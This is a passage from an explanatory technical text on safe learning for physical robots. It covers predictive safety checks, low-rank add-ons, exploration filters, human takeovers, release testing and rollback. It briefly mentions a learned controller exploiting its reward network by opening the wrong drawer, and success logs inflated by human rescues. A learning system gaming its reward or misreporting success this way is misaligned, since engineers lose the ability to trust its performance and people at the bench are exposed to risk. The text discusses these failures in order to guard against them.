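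The copy starts from the same state estimate as the controller, so it repeats the sensors' errors. If a frozen image shows an empty fixture, the simulated fixture is empty too, and the look-ahead approves a movement into anything that has arrived there since. The alarm can also miss sensor errors. If someone knocks an overhead camera 20 mm out of place, the forecast and the next measurement are both off by 20 mm, so they still agree. A comparison with an independent sensor, such as the force sensor or a switch in the fixture, is more likely to reveal the error. In one test, Shan and colleagues gave Safe-Guard the robot state from a different recording, and its balanced accuracy fell from 95.7% to 80.1%.

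The copy doesn't include objects that the sensors haven't detected. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a transparent obstacle, and Kim and colleagues assume that the map of free space is already cautious enough. One cautious option is to treat all unseen space as occupied. At the bench this would often prevent useful work, because the arm blocks the overhead camera's view of the place it is reaching for.

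People are even harder to predict, because someone walking at 1.6 m/s could reach any point within 1.6 m in one second. A copy that allowed for every possible path would stop the arm almost constantly, and one that assumed people keep walking in a straight line would be wrong whenever someone turned. Predicting only for the time taken by one instruction and a stop reduces the range to 0.48 m, but the scanner's separation distance already covers this. The copy is therefore more useful for protecting the fixture and the parts.

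Contact remains difficult at short range too. Ahmed and Begum report that their copy predicted success for 8% of the real grasp failures. Shan and colleagues tried a check based on the exact shapes of all objects. It reduced the runs that began to go wrong with an unwanted contact from 52 to 11, but it reduced those that began to go wrong with a slip or a fall only from 56 to 49, because shape alone doesn't determine whether a grip will hold. Safe-Guard reduced the slips and falls to 25. An engineer could reasonably trust a geometric forecast to keep the hand away from the fixture, but would want a force or touch sensor to confirm the grip.

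Online learning can also make a check out of date. The score in *TAIL-Safe* describes what one particular controller will do next, so it may be wrong after an update. In *WAtcher*, the controller and the predictor share a network, so an update to the part that produces actions could also change the forecasts. Hand-written fallbacks and fixed shields don't have this problem.

### When the copy is late or fails

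If a forecast is used only to rank the options, the robot can carry on without it when it is late. Zhong and colleagues set a limit of 300 ms, after which the robot uses the controller's own choice if the shield accepts it. When a nearby computer made the forecasts over a network, 0.4% of decisions exceeded the limit.

If the forecast is the safety check itself, the robot should start the fallback that the copy simulated when it approved the previous instruction, rather than send an unchecked one. The fallback has to run on a processor close to the motors, so that it still works if the copy's computer crashes. The bench watchdog waits 0.15 s after the last instruction before it brakes, but the copy approved only 0.1 s of movement. Engineers would have to shorten the wait or have the copy simulate the full 0.15 s, in which the hand can travel 5 cm farther than in 0.1 s.

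Sometimes the check finishes on time but rejects every option. Zhong and colleagues' robot then stops. If it needs to get moving again, it can back up to the last state that had a permitted option, generate more options or ask a person to take over. The researchers count how often each of these happens, since a robot that hardly ever moves would also have few collisions.

A copy that delivers wrong forecasts on time is harder to notice, and the divergence alarm is the main protection against it. After an alarm or a crash, the arm should make a slow test movement away from people and parts, and return to full speed only when the copy's forecasts match the measurements again.

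## Learning on the physical robot and approving each update

A controller can start learning on the physical robot once it has passed its simulated tests and a filter and a running copy are in place to check its instructions. Engineers first have to decide how much of the controller may change, how far its behavior may differ from what it does now, who can take over from it, and when a change takes effect.

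### What learning may change

Training every parameter in the network gives the controller the most room to improve, but an update can then alter any of its behaviour. Engineers can instead freeze the network and train only a small add-on, or keep a fixed controller and train a separate program that adds a correction to its output.

| What learning may change | How far an instruction can move | How to undo it |
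|---|---|---|
| All parameters | Anywhere the network's output can go | Reload the old parameters |
| An add-on to a frozen network | No fixed limit, but in fewer ways | Remove the add-on |
| A correction to a fixed controller | As far as engineers allow | Switch off the correction |

A learned correction to a fixed controller's commands is the easiest to bound. Suppose the fixed controller commands 0.6 m/s and the correction can add or subtract at most 0.1 m/s. The arm then receives a command between 0.5 and 0.7 m/s, even if learning has gone badly wrong. But an error of 0.1 m/s that lasts one second still takes the hand 10 cm off its path unless the fixed controller compensates.

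A safe controller with a correction added to it can also be unsafe. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, tested this combination on a simulated drone. The drone broke its limits about 1,260 times per training run, compared with about 2,440 when the same algorithm learned without a fixed controller.

### A rank-1 add-on for a four-legged robot

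Daneshmand and colleagues used an add-on in SLowRL, their method for refining a simulation-trained controller on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The technique, low-rank adaptation, comes from large language models. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, $W_0$. SLowRL freezes that table and adds the product of two much smaller ones:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For example, if a layer has 256 inputs and 256 outputs, $W_0$ holds 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers, and ordinary training would adjust all of them. With a rank-1 add-on, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row, each with 256 numbers. Their product has the same dimensions as $W_0$, but training adjusts only the 512 numbers in $B$ and $A$, or 0.8% of the original count. Over the whole network, SLowRL trained about 99% fewer parameters than ordinary training would.

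The row $A$ reduces the layer's inputs to one number, and the column $B$ turns that number into a pattern of changes to the outputs. Each layer can therefore learn one pattern of change, whose strength depends on the inputs. $B$ starts at zero, so the robot's behaviour is unchanged at first. Rank 1 limits the kind of change but not its size. Doubling every number in $B$ doubles the change, so the robot still needs a separate safety check.

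In SLowRL, this check monitors the robot's state at every step. If it predicts that the body will tilt too far, for example, a recovery controller takes over and brings the robot back to a stable stance. The researchers trained one recovery controller in simulation, with varied masses, friction and pushes, and used it for both trotting and jumping. They defined the safe region by hand because boundaries learned in simulation didn't match the real robot well.

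They counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations during training, averaged over four runs:

| Training method | Failures, trot | Failures, jump |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters, no recovery controller | 14.25 | 69.0 |
| All parameters, with recovery controller | 7.5 | 17.5 |
| Rank-1 add-on, with recovery controller | 0 | 2.0 |

The paper doesn't make clear whether these runs took place on the robot or in simulation. Its text also reports 27 failures where the table lists 17.5, and no failures in any run with the add-on, although the table lists an average of 2.0 for the jump. The methods rank the same with either set of numbers.

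Daneshmand and colleagues argue that the add-on itself works as a safety filter, because it has too few degrees of freedom to learn violent, jerky control. The table partly supports this, since failures fell further when the add-on replaced full training. But it has no row for the add-on without the recovery controller, so the add-on's safety on its own is unknown.

The headline saving of 46.5% in training time is the average of 38% for the trot and 55% for the jump, both measured in transfer between two simulators. On the real robot, the team compared the methods only on the jump. In 60 minutes the add-on raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full training with the recovery controller levelled off near −15. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's position and speed, which a deployed robot would have to estimate itself.

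A larger add-on didn't help. In tests with ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the rank-1 version regained the original performance first, after 75 minutes, and the others hadn't overtaken it after 230 minutes. The researchers expect stairs or debris to need a higher rank. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward, needed its own add-on. When it was left frozen, its estimates still reflected the physics of the first simulator, and the controller never learned a good gait.

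### Limiting what the robot tries

Muraccioli and colleagues argue against strict limits during training because such limits restrict exploration and slow learning. They apply their filter when the robot goes into use. This makes sense for a controller that trains in simulation, but one that learns on the physical robot trains while it works, so it needs the limits from the start.

One approach is to calculate in advance which actions the robot may try. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Ideas from Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses a model to find all the combinations of state and action from which the robot can stay within its limits. A filter then moves every action the learner proposes onto this set, both during learning and afterwards. On a laboratory rig with one degree of freedom, the learner explored safely and settled on a stable controller. Like reachability analysis, this method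 would be much harder to apply to a seven-joint arm.

A set fixed in advance also can't take account of what the robot learns about itself. Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, developed a filter, part of a method called Dyna-SAuR, that loosens as its model improves:

1. Several networks learn to predict the robot's motion from recorded data. Where their predictions disagree, the method treats the model as uncertain.
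2. In rollouts inside this model, a filter learns to avoid both failures and uncertain situations.
3. Once the filter passes an evaluation, the controller learns with the filter on and collects new data.
4. The networks retrain on the larger data set. They are now certain about more situations, so the next filter can allow more.

If the bench arm's recordings covered speeds up to 0.4 m/s, such a filter would at first limit the hand to roughly that speed. Data from near that limit might make the model reliable at 0.45 m/s, and the next filter could allow that. In simulations of a cart balancing a pole and a two-legged walker, Dyna-SAuR reduced failures during training by at least a factor of 100 compared with established methods. It needs some recorded data to start, and its filter protects the robot only where the model is right. The networks' predictions can all agree and still be wrong,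 for example if every recording used light parts.

Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *Equilibrium of Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, describe the same loop in general terms. A larger zone for exploring gives a more accurate model, which allows a larger zone, and they define the goal of safe exploration as the point where the two balance. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness* (2026) applies a similar idea to drones. Software learns the disturbances acting on the drone during flight and recalculates the safe set to match, so that overly pessimistic assumptions don't restrict the learner.

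Some methods come with safety proofs. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) starts from cautious controllers trained offline or in simulation and proves, under certain regularity assumptions, that the safety limits hold with high probability throughout learning. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and aerial robots, bounds violations throughout training if the first controller is safe. If it isn't, violations fall towards the bound. Engineers need a number for "high probability" before they can use such a guarantee on a physical robot. If a bound allowed one violation in 1,000 rollouts, and each placement counted as a rollout, an arm that places a part every 5 s could still have almost six violations in an eight-hour shift.

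At the bench, a learned filter could loosen only within the fixed limits of 1.0 m/s and 0.80 m, which European law doesn't allow learning to change. Any loosening would also be an update and need the same approval as a new controller.

### Stepping in when the risk is unclear

Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, tested limits on exploration with a real Franka arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector. Pressing too hard or entering a forbidden area above the motherboard counted as unsafe. One network estimated both the risk of each proposed action and how much evidence supported that estimate. If the risk was too high or there was too little evidence, control passed to a recovery controller trained on 200 recoveries that people had demonstrated by remote control.

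Each method had three separate three-hour learning sessions:

| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No recovery controller | 56 | 71% |
| Recovery when an earlier type of network predicts risk | 35 | 68% |
| Recovery when the new network predicts risk | 32 | 66% |
| Recovery when it predicts risk or lacks evidence | 15 | 83% |

Most of the improvement came from intervening when there was little evidence. When the new network used only its risk estimate, it did barely better than the earlier type. In this case, the safest method also learned the task best.

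Still, 15 events in three hours is one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu don't promise to eliminate them. In a separate test of its predictions, the network detected 82% of unsafe rollouts in familiar scenes but only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects or rearranged the cables, changes that happen on a workbench every day. That rate of events may be acceptable during learning if they damage a connector, but not if the robot hits someone's hand.

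A sudden switch to a recovery controller can also disrupt learning. If the filter replaces many different proposals with the same safe action, they all have the same outcome, and the learner can't tell which proposal was better. Cao and colleagues therefore blend the two actions gradually, in a method they call AutoSafe:

$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0 well inside the safe region and rises to 1 at its edge. Suppose the bench controller proposes 0.8 m/s, with a random variation of 0.1 m/s for exploration, and the safe action is to stop. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the arm receives a command of 0.4 m/s with a variation of 0.05 m/s. At $\lambda = 0.9$ it receives 0.08 m/s with a variation of 0.01 m/s. The robot therefore explores less as it approaches the edge of the safe region.

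The learner also adjusts how late $\lambda$ rises. Halfway to the edge, the weight is 0.38 at the gentlest setting that Cao and colleagues allow, but under 0.01 at a much sharper one. Learning can therefore delay the safe action's influence, and only its full takeover at the edge is fixed. Blending can also fail when the learned action passes an obstacle on the left and the safe one passes it on the right, because their average may run into it.

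In the main simulated comparison, AutoSafe had no violations on any of four tasks, whereas abrupt switching averaged 50 per training run on the drone and earned far less reward. When the researchers set the safe controller to take over as late as possible, AutoSafe averaged one violation per run on both the drone and a four-legged robot. They also tested AutoSafe on a physical cart that balances a pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, controlled the cart 50 times a second while a workstation learned and occasionally sent new parameters. Over three runs, the cart's performance improved and it relied less on the safe controller. However, the violation counts come only from simulation, and a cart on a short track is much simpler than an arm at a shared bench.

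### Who can take over

A person can also do the correcting. HIL-SERL, the 2024 system used in the memory-card and timing-belt experiments described earlier, added the supervisor's corrections to the same training data as the demonstrations and the robot's own attempts, so the controller got examples of what to do in the situations it handled badly. Gu and colleagues' two-armed robot learned from human takeovers in a similar way.

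A supervisor can step in to save a task but reacts too slowly to protect a person at the bench. If the supervisor takes 0.7 s to react, the robot's hand travels 0.7 m at full speed before it begins to brake and another 0.1 m while braking. The scanner reacts in 0.1 s, so the hand travels only 0.1 m before it begins to brake.

Watching a robot all day also takes a lot of a person's time, and Wan and colleagues describe systems that request human help when they need it. ThriftyDAgger requests a takeover when the situation is unfamiliar or likely to end in failure, within a limit on how often it may interrupt someone. Sirius-Fleet predicts failures across a whole fleet and relaxes its thresholds as the controllers improve. A threshold relaxed because one version performed well could stay relaxed when a worse version follows. Engineers could avoid this by resetting the thresholds at each update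 and relaxing them again only after the new version has built up its own record.

Takeovers can also inflate the success rate. If the supervisor rescues 10 placements out of 100 and all 100 parts end up in place, the controller succeeded 90 times. A log of only the final results would show 100%, and a reward based on those results would also reward the controller for the 10 attempts that needed rescuing.

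### When an update takes effect

If the bench arm got a new version after every five successful placements, as Gu and colleagues' robot did, it would have a new controller every 25 s, or about 1,150 in an eight-hour shift. Even a simple physical test of 300 placements takes 25 minutes, so the learner would replace each version long before its test finished.

Alternatively, the learner can produce any number of versions on a separate computer and send the robot only an occasional one that has passed a release check. The cart-pole experiment already had this layout, with the learner on a workstation and the controller on the machine, and the check would go on the connection between them. Gu and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches suggests that waiting does little harm, although immediate updates might show more of an advantage in a longer comparison on a job that changes quickly.

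### The release check

Engineers begin the check by freezing the candidate. They save the network with everything else that affects its behaviour, including the filter and its settings, the camera calibration and the limits on instructions. They also store a checksum, a short code calculated from the files, so that the robot's software can reject any version that differs from the tested one. They include the filter because the controller has learned to work with it. The method in *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which trains four-legged robots to play a touchdown game against an opponent, requires the same filter in training and in use.

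The candidate then goes through two kinds of simulated test. The fixed tests are the same for every version and include every failure ever seen at the bench, so a fault that comes back shows up at once. If a team keeps choosing the version that scores best on the same scenarios, some of that score will be luck, so the candidate also needs a second kind of test, with new scenarios drawn at random and used only once.

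A network that supplied the reward during learning shouldn't be the judge in either kind of test. The controller has had thousands of attempts to find behaviour that the network scores too highly, as happened with the arm that learned to open the wrong drawer. Wan and colleagues list three ways to validate a judge: by its resistance to this kind of exploitation, its agreement with human labels, and the performance of the controllers it trains.

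Engineers next compare the candidate with the last approved version. Running both in the same scenarios gives much more information than comparing two averages. Suppose the approved version breaks a limit in 8 of 1,000 scenarios and the candidate in 12, with 6 scenarios in common. The candidate then has 6 new violations and avoids 2 old ones. If the two versions were equally safe, a split at least this unfavourable to the candidate would happen about 14% of the time, so engineers can't conclude from the counts alone that the candidate is worse. But they can examine the six rollouts with new violations. If all six involve a sleeve crossing the camera's view, they have found a fault that the averages would have hidden.

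If engineers compare each update only with the last approved version and allow it to raise the violation rate by 0.1 percentage points, 20 updates can raise the rate by 2 percentage points without any of them failing the comparison. Engineers can prevent this by also comparing each update with the first approved version and setting a fixed maximum violation rate.

A candidate that passes in simulation moves to the arm, where its speed and its contact with people increase in stages. With illustrative numbers, the plan could look like this:

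| Stage | Top speed | Who is at the bench | Required before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 m/s | Nobody, only a dummy hand that measures force | 300 placements without a violation (75 minutes) |
| 2 | 0.5 m/s | The same | 300 more (40 minutes) |
| 3 | 1.0 m/s | The same | 300 more (25 minutes) |
| 4 | 0.5 m/s | The usual worker, with the scanner still set to 0.80 m | One shift without a violation |
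| 5 | 1.0 m/s | The usual worker | Normal use, with monitoring |

The slow stage limits the damage but also hides some faults. During the 0.1 s delay, the robot moves only 2.5 cm at 0.25 m/s, compared with 10 cm at full speed, so a controller that handles delay badly may seem to work well until the third stage. The first three stages take 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is practical once a day but not every 25 s.

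In a fleet, the order in which robots receive an update also matters. In *Learning while Deploying*, 16 robots shared one controller, so a bad update could have reached all of them at once. Releasing each update to one robot first would limit the damage, though that robot's bench may not have the conditions that cause problems at other benches.

### The cost of testing again and again

The risk of approving an unsafe version grows with every version tested. If the release check passes 5% of unsafe versions, the chance that it will pass at least one of 20 unsafe versions is about 64% ($1 - 0.95^{20}$).

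If one update in ten is unsafe, it would take about 200 updates to produce 20 unsafe versions. At one update per working day, that is less than a year.

More testing reduces the risk. Suppose an "unsafe" version is one that breaks a limit in 1% of rollouts, and a version passes only if it has no violations at all:

| Rollouts without a violation | Unsafe versions that pass | Chance that at least one of 20 gets through |
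|---|---|---|
| 299 | 5% | 64% |
| 459 | 1% | 18% |
| 594 | 0.26% | 5% |

Doubling the number of rollouts lowers the overall risk from 64% to 5%, and the extra rollouts are easy to run in simulation. If nobody knows how many updates there will be, engineers can allow a 2.5% risk of error for the first, 1.25% for the second, and halve it for each later update, so the total never exceeds 5%. Each halving adds about 69 rollouts, so the twentieth update needs about 1,680.

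A stricter test also rejects more good versions. A controller that breaks a limit in one rollout in 1,000 fails the 299-rollout test about 26% of the time and the 594-rollout test about 45% of the time. Engineers can set a larger number of rollouts in advance and allow a few violations instead of rerunning failed tests, provided that they examine each violation.

This arithmetic covers only bad luck. Extra simulated rollouts don't reduce the reality gap, so they can't replace the trials on the arm.

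### Keeping a way back

The robot should keep the last approved version in memory, ready to run. An add-on like SLowRL's makes it simple to return to the original controller, because setting $B$ to zero restores the frozen network exactly. To return to the last approved version after several updates, engineers also need to keep its values of $A$ and $B$. The switch should happen while the arm is at rest between placements, because two controllers may plan the same movement differently. In an emergency, the filter, the fallback controller and the scanner have to act first, since they work within a fraction of a second.

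Engineers also have to decide what triggers a return to the approved version. One useful signal is how often the filter intervenes. Suppose it intervenes in 1% of placements with the approved version, and the rule is to go back after at least 4 interventions in any block of 100 placements. A new version that is no worse would trigger the rule in 1.8% of blocks, or about once a shift. One that needs the filter three times as often would trigger it in 35% of blocks, which gives a 73% chance of catching it within 300 placements, or 25 minutes. A single violation of a safety limit should also trigger a return.

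Restoring the old controller leaves the data that produced the bad version in storage, and training on them again could cause the same fault in the next update. The critic needs to be restored too, because it has learned to score the withdrawn version's behaviour. The old controller may also no longer suit the robot. If the gripper has worn since that controller was approved, the robot could drop parts it used to hold, so it should restart at reduced speed.

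### Should the robot learn while people are nearby?

The simplest way to protect people while a robot explores is to have it explore when nobody is there. At night, with the bench closed off, 15 unsafe events in three hours might break a few connectors. The full release check can finish before the worker arrives in the morning, and the controller then stays the same all day.

A robot that learns in use can learn from situations that don't arise on an empty bench at night, such as someone reaching across the camera's view, leaving a cup in the wrong place or handing over a part at an odd angle. Shithil and Liu's network made weaker predictions in rearranged scenes, which shows how much such differences can matter. A daily update also comes too late for changes within a shift, such as a new batch of heavier parts.

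Much of this supports collecting data during the day, which doesn't require changing the controller. The arm can run a frozen controller that makes no deliberate experiments and record its work, and the learner can use the recordings that night. The recordings will contain few faster paths because the arm didn't deliberately try any, but it can try them once the bench is empty. To handle changes within a shift, it may be enough to use a frozen controller that adapts through its memory, or to add a correction of at most 0.1 m/s that engineers have tested at both ends of its range.

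For the bench arm, the case for learning away from people is stronger, because immediate updates seem to gain little and the worker would bear the risk of each untested version. The choice is harder for a robot in a home, which may have no closed-off place to practise. A laboratory copy of the home will leave out much of what the robot has to learn. The owner could let it practise at low speed when nobody is in the room, but someone would have to make sure the room stayed empty.
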